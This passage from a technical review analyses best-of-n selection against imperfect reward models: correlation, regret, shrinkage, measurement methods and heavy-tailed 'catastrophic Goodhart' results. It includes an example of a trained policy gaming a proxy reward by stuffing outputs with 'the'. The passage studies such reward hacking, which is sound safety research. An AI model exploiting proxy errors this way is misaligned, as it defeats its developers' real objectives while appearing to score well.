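True gain and regret both grow with n, always in the ratio ρ to 1 − ρ. Regret grows because a larger set contains better candidates that the scorer can fail to select, so its growth is not evidence that selection has started to do harm.

ρ is the share of the attainable gain that the selector captures, whatever the units of the proxy. Wen and colleagues measure this share by optimising once against the proxy and once against the gold reward, with identical settings, and dividing the first run's gain in gold reward by the second's. Under the normal model with best-of-n, their ratio equals ρ.

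*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives the same regret from a model of the reward model's internals. It represents each answer as a point in a high-dimensional space, where true reward depends on a few directions. The proxy agrees with true reward on those directions and adds a spurious score for the others. If the points are normally distributed, the spurious part acts as noise and the regret is σ_V m_n (1 − 1/√(1 + r²)), where r is the standard deviation of the spurious part divided by σ_V. This matches the earlier formula because 1/√(1 + r²) = ρ. The proof requires the spurious part to be uncorrelated with true reward.

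Yu and colleagues then add a penalty that grows with a candidate's distance from the trusted directions. They prove that, with a large enough penalty and a good estimate of that distance, regret has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n, so the share captured approaches 1 as n grows. They call the setting a simplified abstraction. Still, the result shows that ρ is a ceiling only when selection uses nothing about a candidate except its score.

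Another measure of a selector is how often it picks the truly best candidate. For two candidates, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 75% at a correlation of ρ = 0.707. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulates larger sets, where a 50% chance of picking the best requires a correlation of about 0.83 for 16 candidates and 0.91 for 100. At a correlation of 0.25, the chance is 58% for two candidates and 11% for 20, compared with 5% for a random pick from 20. At any fixed positive correlation below 1, the chance falls towards zero as n grows, but more slowly than the 1/n of a random pick, and the average true reward of the selected candidate keeps rising. Rarely picking the best candidate at large n is therefore weak evidence against a selector.

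### Older uses of the formula

Animal breeders face the same problem. They can measure a ram's fleece, but its lambs inherit only its genes. Breeders write the *response to selection* as R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents' average lies above the flock's, and h², the *heritability*, is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genes parents pass on additively. The genes correspond to true reward, the measured fleece to the proxy, and the environment to the noise. Heritability is therefore ρ² when the proxy is true reward plus noise.

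Suppose fleece weight has a standard deviation of 1 kg and a heritability of 0.25. The heaviest fleece among 16 rams averages 1.77 kg above the mean, and that ram's genetic value averages 0.44 kg above it. A lamb gets half its genes from the ram, so with average ewes the lambs' fleeces average 0.22 kg above the mean.

In *Improvement by Means of Selection* (1951), William Cochran studied the general problem of selecting candidates for a quality that can't be observed when choosing, using other measurements. He showed that ranking candidates by the expected value of that quality, given the measurements, produces the highest average quality among those selected. When the score is the only measurement and the expected value rises with it, this is the same as ranking by score.

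In order statistics, the winner's true reward is called a *concomitant*, meaning the value paired with an observation that holds a given rank on another variable. David (1978), in *Order Statistics and Nonparametric Statistics*, reports that he named concomitants and was the first to study them as a class. According to Scaria, David's 1973 paper used the straight-line equation above, with independent normal Z, and Bhattacharya introduced the same idea at almost the same time under the name *induced order statistics*. David's applications included ranking many items by a cheap measurement to choose the few that get an expensive one, and predicting how a candidate who came r-th in one test would rank in a later one.

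David and his co-authors found the average later rank for large groups. A candidate z standard deviations above the mean on score has an average quantile on true reward of

Φ(ρz/√(2 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.707, a candidate at z = 2 scores higher than 97.7% of the others but, on average, has a higher true reward than 88% of them.

This literature also covers keeping several of the top scorers and then finding out which of them is truly best. In 1994, Nagaraja and David proposed rating such a screen by the average true value of the best candidate kept, divided by that of the best candidate overall. In the jointly normal case, this ratio equals ρ when the screen keeps only one candidate. Keeping more raises the ratio, which is the argument for showing a user the top four answers when the scorer is weak.

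### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

Decision analysts call the gap between score and reality the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is m_3 and is entirely error.

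When the options' true values differ, the expected disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, because an error in their original simulation had understated the disappointment.

| Spacing of true values | Original disappointment | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
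| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

A decision-maker who picks the best option 90% of the time can still expect to overestimate its value by 0.2 standard deviations of the error.

For best-of-n, the expected disappointment is the proxy gain minus the true gain, which is the average amount by which the winner's proxy score exceeds its true reward. On the true-reward-plus-noise scale it is (1 − ρ²)σ_S m_n, or 1.25 in the worked example. Regret, the gap between the winner's true reward and that of the candidate with the highest true reward, is 0.52 in the same example. *Valuing Winners*, a 2026 paper on randomised experiments, makes a related distinction between regret and two kinds of winner's curse, and finds that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker cares about.

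Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible true values before seeing any estimates, and updates it with each estimate. With a normal prior and normal noise, the updated mean is the calibrated score, found by multiplying the estimate's distance from the prior mean by σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_ε²) and adding the result to the prior mean. This is called *shrinkage*. In the worked example, it reduces a top score of 2.50 to 1.25 and eliminates the expected disappointment. The regret is still 0.52 because shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change which candidate wins.

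Shrinkage can change the winner if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose σ_V = 1 and the average is 0. Answer A scores 2.0 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and answer B scores 1.6 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Shrinkage lowers A to 1.0 but B only to 1.28, so B should win. This is Cochran's rule with the reliability of the score counted as one of the measurements. Applying it requires a noise estimate for each candidate, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide.

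Teams at Meta launch the product changes that look best in randomised tests, then find that the effects are smaller than estimated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the estimates by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor instead of using one for all. In simulations and on company data, this method reduced the bias more than existing methods did.

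The conversion depends on the prior. In an earlier version of that paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. For best-of-n, a wrong prior usually means a wrong ρ. If the true correlation is 0.707 but the analyst assumes 0.8, multiplying the proxy gain of 2.50 by ρ² gives a predicted true gain of 1.60 instead of 1.25, which is 28% too high. Using ρσ_V m_n with a correct σ_V gives 1.41, which is 13% too high. The second method roughly halves the error because it uses ρ only once, but it requires a separate measurement of how much true reward varies among the candidates.

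## Measuring the correlation for a particular reward model

To forecast the true gain, ρσ_V m_n, an analyst has to measure the correlation ρ and the standard deviation of true reward, σ_V. Both depend on the reward model, the language model and the kind of prompt, so values measured on another system are only rough estimates.

The measurement needs a gold reward and takes five steps.

1. Choose a few hundred prompts at random from those that the system will handle.
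2. For each prompt, draw k candidates from the language model that best-of-n will use, at the same settings.
3. Score every candidate with the reward model and with the gold measure.
4. Within each prompt, rank the proxy scores and replace the score ranked r from the bottom with Φ⁻¹((r − 0.375)/(k + 0.25)). This is Blom's approximation applied to every rank, and it gives the scores a bell curve.
5. Within each prompt, compute the correlation between these normal scores and the gold rewards, and the standard deviation of the gold rewards. Average the product ρσ_V over the prompts and multiply by m_n.

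With few candidates per prompt, it is better to compute the product in step 5 directly, as the slope of the best-fitting line of gold reward against normal score. Multiplying the two sample values underestimates the product by about an eighth on average with 4 candidates and by 4% with 16. The slope has almost no such bias.

Averaging ρ and σ_V separately and then multiplying the averages can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose ρ is 0.9 on a prompt where σ_V is 1 mark, and 0.1 on a prompt where σ_V is 19 marks. The average ρ is 0.5 and the average σ_V is 10 marks, which gives 5 marks per unit of m_n. The correct figure is the average of the two products, 0.9 and 1.9, which is 1.4 marks.

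The random choice in step 1 matters for the same reason. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong, but excludes most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. That makes sense for comparing reward models, but a forecast based on the remaining prompts would be too high for a system that also handles very easy and very hard ones.

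Step 4 matters when a proxy gives coarse or bunched scores. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short Python programs and had language models judge the code without running it. Unit tests supplied the gold reward. One judge's raw scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results, yet its picks from 32 programs earned 74% of the gold reward that a perfect judge's picks would have earned. An estimate based on ranks and on the actual distribution of gold rewards predicted that share with a median error of 4.1% across 21 problems. The 74% looks high next to the correlation partly because it includes reward that a random pick would also earn.

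### Why pooling prompts inflates the correlation

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to an easy question and three answers to a hard one.

| Question | Proxy scores | Marks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7, 8, 9 | 80, 70, 90 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3 | 20, 30, 10 | −0.50 |
| All six answers | | | 0.93 |

Picking the top-scoring answer gains 10 marks on the easy question and loses 10 on the hard one, so the average gain is zero. The six answers together have a correlation of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 31 marks, which would predict a gain of about 24 marks for the best of three, even though the scores only distinguish the easy question from the hard one.

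Pooling can also make the correlation too low, because each prompt's average score is arbitrary, and differences between those averages add noise that doesn't affect which response best-of-n selects.

In Zhang and He's *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a language model wrote 30 candidate titles for each scholarly paper, and a reward model trained on many users' data chose one. The gold reward was word overlap with the title the user had written. The correlation between the two rewards, computed for each user, averaged 0.24. This would predict a modest gain from selection, but the chosen titles did no better than random picks. Among the candidates for a single paper, the correlation was negative in 46% of cases. With 30 candidates, sampling error alone would make about 50% of the correlations negative if every true correlation were zero, and about 10% if every true correlation were 0.24.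 The observed 46% therefore implies a within-prompt correlation near zero, which is consistent with the lack of gain.

### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

Most published tests of reward models report *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. For jointly normal rewards and two random candidates, accuracy determines the correlation:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

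The differences in proxy reward and true reward between two candidates are jointly normal with mean zero, and their correlation is also ρ. In standard units, the proxy difference is X and the true difference is ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates positive from negative proxy differences, another does the same for true differences, and the angle between the lines is arccos(ρ). The reward model ranks the pair wrongly when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. The wedges take up 2 arccos(ρ) of the full 2π, so accuracy is 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

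| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | True gain from the best of 16 (in σ_V) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |

The same gain in accuracy raises ρ more when accuracy is low. Going from 60% to 65% raises ρ by 0.15, while going from 85% to 90% raises it by 0.06. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so the formula gives the correlation for normal scores (step 4) whatever units the reward model uses.

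### Where the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula doesn't apply to right-or-wrong gold labels. If a reward model ranks the correct answer higher in 75% of pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer, the formula gives ρ = 0.71. But if the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, the correlation between score and label is about 0.43 when half of the answers are correct, and 0.28 when a tenth are. Even the right correlation is a poor guide at large n. When half of the answers are correct, using it gives a 120% probability that the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is correct. For such tasks, it is better to estimate the calibration curve, which is the average true reward at each score quantile, than to estimate ρ.

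The formula also overestimates the correlation when pairs are chosen to have true rewards that are far apart. On random pairs, whose true rewards differ by 1.13σ_V on average, a reward model with ρ = 0.5 is right 67% of the time. On pairs that differ by exactly 2σ_V, it is right 79% of the time, and the formula then gives a correlation of 0.80.

Benchmarks often contain such pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick one good answer out of four. In one category, the bad answers were replies to a slightly rewritten prompt, so they missed the point of the original. The leading reward model picked correctly 98% of the time in that category, but only 66% of the time in one about following precise instructions. The pairwise formula also can't convert these scores, because a random choice among four answers is correct 25% of the time. Reward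 models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the benchmark's predecessor, which shows how much a score depends on how the benchmark's builders chose the answers.

### Correcting for noisy gold labels

Gold labels contain errors too. If a label equals true reward plus independent noise, the measured correlation is ρ√r, where r is the *reliability* of the labels, the share of their variance that comes from true reward. An analyst can estimate r by labelling the same candidates twice, independently, and computing the correlation between the two sets of labels within a prompt. Dividing the measured correlation by √r recovers ρ, and multiplying the labels' standard deviation by √r recovers σ_V.

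Suppose σ_V is 10 marks, ρ is 0.6 and the marker's errors have a standard deviation of 10 marks. Then r is 0.5, the measured correlation is 0.42 and the measured standard deviation is 14.1 marks. Their product is 6.0 marks, the same as the true product, because the two distortions cancel. A forecast of true gain therefore needs no correction for independent label noise, although noisier labels require more data. Correcting ρ but not the standard deviation would give 8.5 marks, which is 41% too high. The corrected ρ is still needed to work out what share of the attainable gain the selector captures.

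Pairwise labels work in the same way. With noisy labels, the arcsine formula returns ρ√r, and applying the same formula to the rate at which two labellers agree gives r. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which implies r = 0.66. For a reward model that agreed with such labels 65% of the time, the uncorrected correlation would be 0.45 and the corrected one 0.56. The correction assumes that labellers err mostly on close calls. If they instead mislabelled 16% of all pairs at random, which would also produce 73% agreement, the corrected correlation would be 0.64.

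These corrections don't help when the gold measure shares the proxy's mistakes. If both favour long answers, the measured correlation is too high. Two sets of labels with the same bias will also tend to agree, which makes r look high as well. This is a particular risk when the gold reward is another reward model with the same base model or training data as the proxy.

### How many samples a given precision needs

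For a single prompt with k ≥ 8 candidates, the standard error of the slope is about σ_V √((1 − ρ²/2)/(k − 2)). With ρ = 0.6 and k = 16, this is 0.24σ_V, or 40% of the true slope ρσ_V. The average over P prompts has a standard error of √((τ² + e²)/P), where e is the single-prompt error and τ is the standard deviation of the true ρσ_V between prompts.

The next table shows what 3,200 scored answers can achieve if ρ = 0.6 and τ = 0.3σ_V.

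| Prompts | Candidates per prompt | Standard error (in σ_V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.029 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.023 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 64 | 0.045 |

Choosing between 4 and 16 candidates per prompt makes little difference. With 200 prompts and 16 candidates, the 95% interval extends about 9% of the estimate on either side, and halving its width takes four times as many prompts. An analyst can calculate the interval without knowing τ, because the standard deviation of the measured slopes divided by √P already includes its effect.

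Pairwise labels give a less precise estimate of ρ and no estimate of σ_V. If a reward model is right on 70% of 1,000 random pairs, the 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.51 to 0.66.

### Reward models with the same accuracy can behave differently

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, after randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. For best-of-n, they drew 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts and measured the share of the attainable gain that each proxy captured.

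Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with that share across the pairs. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the correlation was 0.64. But proxies with similar accuracy still captured quite different shares.

Wen and colleagues also derived the accuracy that the normal model predicts, as an integral over the difference in gold reward between two answers, and plotted it against ρ². They called the integral too complex to solve analytically and computed it numerically, but the arcsine formula is its exact solution. Several of the measured proxies lay well away from the predicted curve, perhaps partly because they normalised the rewards before comparing them. If normalising meant dividing each reward by its standard deviation, the matching prediction is ρ instead of ρ², which at 75% accuracy is 0.71 instead of 0.50.

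Two other results are harder to reconcile with the normal model. First, swapping gold and proxy leaves ρ unchanged, so under the model, selecting on either should capture the same share of the gain available in the other. The accuracies were symmetric, but the captured shares were not. Second, gold reward fell as n grew for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, but hardly fell when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels. Jointly normal rewards with a positive correlation can't produce a fall, so the errors must have had some property that accuracy didn't measure.

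The study also found that accuracy on mathematics predicted the results of best-of-n on mathematics prompts better than accuracy in other domains did. Its rank correlation with the result was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code and 0.28 for accuracy on safety questions. With a fixed number of answers to label, several answers per prompt generally predicted results better than more prompts with two answers each, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. This agrees with the table of standard errors, where going from two to four candidates helps and going further does not.

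### Which offline measures predict best-of-n results

Later work has mostly found that accuracy is a good guide to which reward model to use. Malik and colleagues generated 16 candidates per prompt on seven evaluations and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. The same benchmark predicted the results of PPO training only roughly, and differences among the better reward models hardly mattered for those results. Frick and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how well a language model did after retraining on a reward model's choices. That comparison covered only nine reward models, and it included best-of-n results, with up to 32 answers, among the possible predictors, so it doesn't show which measures predict best-of-n results.

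Other results are less encouraging. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that, for reward models that score each step of an argument, accuracy correlates positively with results when the models guide generation, but is not enough to predict which model will do best. For matching individual users' tastes, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between its own ranking of reward models and their ranking in best-of-n, and 0.09 for two alternative test sets. These values are all rounded multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the rankings covered six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.26 from zero.

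The spread of true reward can predict gains without any proxy scores. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared language models on mathematics and code. They used four statistics of the kind that describe how much a model's sampled answers vary and how often they are correct, and these predicted the measured best-of-n gains with a rank correlation of 0.90. We would expect this from the true-gain formula if ρ stays roughly constant while σ_V varies between language models.

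These figures all concern rankings. A rank correlation of 0.90 helps someone choose between systems, but it doesn't predict whether the best one will gain 2 marks or 20. Zhang and He did forecast whole curves, using correlations measured within each prompt and the share of users for whom the reward model was nearly uninformative. Their forecasts were off by 1.7% to 4.4% on average, depending on the reward model. These percentages appear to be relative to the total score, including the part that a random pick would earn, so the error relative to the gain is larger.

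### Why one correlation says little about the top few

The correlation is measured over all candidates, but best-of-n at large n selects only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the rewards are jointly normal, except that the top 1% of candidates by score are only as good as an average candidate. The correlation falls only from 0.60 to 0.56, and pairwise accuracy from 70.5% to 69.7%. At n = 4, the true gain is 10% lower than it would be without the defect. At n = 64, where nearly half of the winners come from the top 1%, the true gain is 55% lower, and a forecast using the measured correlation would be about twice the actual gain.

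Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two calibration curves differ only in the top share δ of candidates, the winners' average true rewards differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the range of true reward. For the top 1%, this bound is 4% of the range at n = 4 and 47% at n = 64. In one of their simulations, selection did harm at large n even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

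Among the top candidates, the slope of gold reward against normal score is a better test of the model than the correlation, since under the model the slope is the same in the top 10% as everywhere else. The correlation is low there even when the model holds, because the top scores differ so little from one another. With ρ = 0.6, it is about 0.29 within the top 10% by score.

In practice, overall ranking quality may be more informative than these examples suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, using answers that Frick and colleagues had published. Accuracy over all candidates was almost as good as a statistic computed from only the top eighth at identifying the cases in which a cap on n helped. The two scored 0.972 and 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the difference was within sampling error. However, a cap helped in only nine of the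 130 tests, and the data include only 32 answers per prompt, so they don't cover larger n.

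## Checking the tails of the error

Two reward models can both have a correlation of 0.707 with true reward even if one is moderately wrong about every answer and the other is nearly perfect on most answers but very wrong about a few. At large n their true gains can be very different, even if the error is independent of true reward in both cases, because best-of-n selection picks the candidate with the largest sum of true reward and error.

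### How a high score divides into true reward and error

Suppose a proxy is the sum of true reward v and an independent error x, both standard normal. A candidate can score 6 with v = 3 and x = 3, or with v = 0 and x = 6. The probability density of (v, x) is proportional to e^(−(v² + x²)/2), which is e^(−9) for the first pair and e^(−18) for the second, so the even split is about 8,100 times as likely. Very large values of either quantity are so rare that most high scores combine moderate amounts of both.

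*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay that grew into a research paper, compares this with a density proportional to e^(−√|x|), which falls much more slowly. For a score of 100, the even split has a density proportional to e^(−14.1) and the lopsided one e^(−10), so the lopsided one is about 63 times as likely. This is because making an already large error larger reduces its density only slightly. A very high score therefore consists almost entirely of true reward or almost entirely of error. If the two have identical distributions, each case occurs half the time. If the error has the heavier tail, it accounts for nearly every score that is high enough.

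The exponential distribution is the boundary between these cases. When both densities are proportional to e^(−|x|), every way of dividing a positive total into two positive parts is equally likely. Error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, and a light tail otherwise. Normal error is light-tailed. *Laplace* error, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b) for some scale b, is also light-tailed, but it is at the boundary because its tail falls exponentially. Pareto and log-normal errors are heavy-tailed. So is *Student-t* error, which looks like a bell curve but has a tail that falls as x^(−ν), so a smaller ν means a heavier tail.

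### What happens at very high scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t, as t grows without limit. Both assume that the error is independent of true reward.

The first, Theorem 5 in their numbering, has three further conditions:

- True reward has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*. This means that the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x, divided by the chance that a single error exceeds x, approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it. The condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail.
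- True reward has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some p > 1, t^p times the chance that true reward exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error exceeds t, approaches zero.

Under these conditions, the average true reward above the threshold approaches the average for all candidates, so extreme selection gains nothing.

The proof relies mainly on a heavy tail being nearly flat over short distances. With Student-t error and ν = 3, an error above 997 is only about 1% more likely than one above 1,000. A candidate with a true reward of 3 is therefore barely more likely to clear a threshold of 1,000 than a candidate with 0, so the candidates that clear it have about the same mix of true rewards as the whole pool. The rest of the proof rules out the exceptions. Very bad candidates are rare and need an even larger error. Candidates with both a large error and a large true reward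 are rare because two large values are less likely than one. Candidates that clear the threshold on true reward alone are rare because true reward has the lighter tail.

Theorem 6 covers the opposite case, in which the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, approaches zero as t grows. Normal error meets this condition. If true reward also has a finite average and no upper limit, the average true reward of candidates above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. For any level c, candidates with true reward below c need at least one more unit of error to clear the threshold than candidates with true reward above c + 1. That extra unit becomes so rare at high thresholds that, for every c, the share of selected candidates below c approaches zero. Laplace error fails the condition because each extra unit reduces the chance by the same factor,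 e^(−1/b).

The theorems also apply to best-of-n, although it doesn't use a threshold. Given the second-highest score, the winner is a random draw from all possible candidates that score higher. The winner's average true reward is therefore the threshold result averaged over the second-highest score, which tends to rise with n.

The theorems describe only the limit of large n, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n for n from 1 to 65,536. True reward had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 except in the Lévy case, where its variance is infinite. These standard deviations give a correlation of 0.89 between proxy and true reward. With normal error, true reward rose throughout. With log-normal or Student-t error, it rose at first and then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. In the sixth, where true reward and error had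 Student-t distributions with ν = 10 and ν = 5, it peaked only near the end of the range. With Lévy error, selection never did noticeably better than a random pick. Each point averages only 100 trials, so the plots show the shape of the curves more reliably than the exact position of the peaks.

### How bad "catastrophic" is

Kwa and colleagues call the outcome of their Theorem 5 *catastrophic Goodhart*. One reader of the earlier essay objected to "catastrophic", arguing that doing only as well as without selection isn't very bad, and that a company might conclude that optimising hard against a flawed proxy is harmless.

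According to the reply, the name echoes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses one skill completely while learning another, and was not meant to suggest a global disaster. The other point in the reply was that the starting point can also be bad. If a company's alignment methods add nothing to a raw language model, the company is left with just that model, and a typical unselected output from a much more capable system might be dangerous.

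For best-of-n the objection is mostly right. People usually start from a model they already consider usable, so the loss is the extra computation and the gain that a smaller n would have delivered. If the error is independent of true reward, the winner's average true reward is never below that of a random pick, at any n, because for any given error a candidate with a higher true reward scores higher and is at least as likely to win. If a measured curve does fall reliably below a random pick, the error must depend on true reward, since no independent error can cause this, however heavy its tail.

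### Why the theorem about training doesn't settle the matter

Theorem 4 in the same paper seems to imply that light tails are enough. It concerns reinforcement learning that maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. According to the theorem, if true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

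This doesn't settle what best-of-n does, because the two procedures weight outputs differently. The best policy in the theorem multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), so an output with an extreme score can get an enormous weight. Best-of-n multiplies the probability by at most n, and the factor depends only on the output's rank.

The theorem also needs a stronger condition than it states. Laplace error with scale b counts as light-tailed, and if true reward is normal, the best policy raises it by σ_V²/β as long as the penalty weight β is above b. Once β falls to b, the average of e^(score/β) is infinite and no best policy exists. The gain therefore never exceeds σ_V²/b, contrary to the theorem's claim of unlimited growth. Even where the theorem holds, it describes only the limit of very weak penalties, so true reward could still fall as the penalty weakens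 toward that limit.

With heavy-tailed error, training can go wrong in a way that best-of-n can't, because best-of-n has to find extreme-scoring outputs by sampling them. Kwa and colleagues prove that a trained policy can then reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, by producing such outputs slightly more often. They tested this on a small language model by adding an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The proxy reward passed a billion and the outputs filled up with "the", even though the KL penalty adjusted itself to a target of 0.5.

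### Rising, levelling off and returning to the start

Many true rewards have a maximum, such as a correctness check that returns 0 or 1. For these rewards and independent error, Gui and colleagues worked out what true reward best-of-n approaches as n grows. The limit depends on the *decay rate* of the error, which is the proportional fall in its density per unit of error. At an error of t, the decay rate is t/σ² for normal error with standard deviation σ, 1/b for Laplace error, and about (ν + 1)/t for Student-t error.

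If two candidates have the same very high score and one has one more unit of true reward, that candidate needs one unit less error to reach the score. The smaller error is about e^λ times as likely, where λ is the limit of the error distribution's decay rate for large errors. Among candidates with very high scores, the distribution of true reward is therefore approximately the original distribution with each value r reweighted by e^(λr).

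| Error | Decay rate for large errors | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Grows without limit | Approaches the highest possible value |
| Laplace | Stays at 1/b | Levels off between the starting average and the highest value |
| Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | Approaches zero | Returns to the starting average |

Suppose that half of all answers are correct and that a correct answer scores one point higher than an incorrect one with the same error. With Laplace error and b = 1, the odds that the winner is correct never rise above e to 1, so at most 73% of winners are correct, however large n is. With b = 0.5 the limit is 88%. The share of correct winners approaches its limit quickly, after which extra candidates add almost nothing. With normal error the share approaches 100%, but the share of incorrect winners shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

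With Student-t error, the share of winners that are correct rises and then falls back towards 50%. The winner's score grows roughly as n^(1/ν), and the decay rate at that score is inversely proportional to it, so the gain over a random pick eventually shrinks as n^(−1/ν). For ν = 3 in the same example, the formula and correction factors from Gui and colleagues give a correct winner about 66% of the time at n = 100, 58% at 1,000 and 54% at 10,000, so each tenfold increase in n roughly halves the remaining gain.

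In this example, the best n rises as the tail of the error gets lighter, from 5 for ν = 1 to 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. Making the error three times as large barely changes these values and mainly affects the height of the peak.

### The Laplace plateau when true reward is normal

The result for bounded rewards doesn't apply directly to the normal model, in which true reward has no maximum. Laplace error still causes a plateau there. For a very high score s, nearly all candidates have a true reward v below s, so their error is s − v and has a density proportional to e^(−(s − v)/b). Multiplying this by the normal density of true reward, with the average set to zero, gives

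e^(−v²/(2σ_V²)) × e^(v/b) × (a factor that doesn't depend on v)

which is a normal density with its centre at σ_V²/b. Above a certain point, a higher score therefore carries no further information about true reward, and the true gain never exceeds σ_V²/b.

In the worked example, σ_V = 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 1, so b is 1/√2 and the plateau is at 1.41.

| n | True gain, normal error | True gain, Laplace error |
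|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 128 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.41 |

At n = 16 the two forecasts differ by about 6%, which a test on a few hundred prompts could easily miss. At n = 1,000 the normal forecast is 62% too high. A better reward model raises the plateau. At a correlation of 0.9 the plateau is 2.92σ_V, which the normal forecast reaches only at about n = 1,000.

### Simulations with different error distributions

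Gui and colleagues checked their predictions with simulated candidates. In the main set, true reward was uniform between −√3 and √3, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error was normal, Laplace or Student-t with ν between 2.5 and 30, scaled to produce six correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and counted a fall only if its confidence interval excluded zero.

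True reward never fell with normal or Laplace error. It fell at all six correlations when ν was 2.5, 3, 4 or 6. At ν = 10 the results were at the transition between falling and not falling, and at ν = 30 true reward was still rising at n = 512.

The ν = 30 curves must eventually turn, because that error is heavy-tailed too. But the factor n^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 at n = 512 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. In practice, someone choosing between n = 8 and n = 64 can treat Student-t error with ν = 30 as normal.

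A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. With ν = 2.5, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the drop between the peak and n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02.

Gui and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions of true reward. When it was normal, 17 of the 54 combinations showed a fall, compared with 24 in the main set. Both totals include combinations with a multiplicative error, whose size depends on true reward. A normal distribution, unlike a bounded one, occasionally produces a candidate good enough to outscore those with large errors.

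### A rare scoring glitch

Errors without heavy tails can also cause trouble. Suppose true reward is normal with σ_V = 1 and the reward model scores 99% of candidates perfectly. It scores the other 1%, chosen at random, 10 points too high, perhaps because of a formatting quirk unrelated to quality.

This reward model looks very accurate on ordinary tests. It misranks a random pair only when exactly one candidate has the glitch and that candidate is the worse one, so its pairwise accuracy is 99%. The arcsine formula converts this accuracy to a correlation above 0.999, and the normal model then predicts nearly all of the attainable gain.

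| n | Average true reward of the winner | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.54 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 2.75 |
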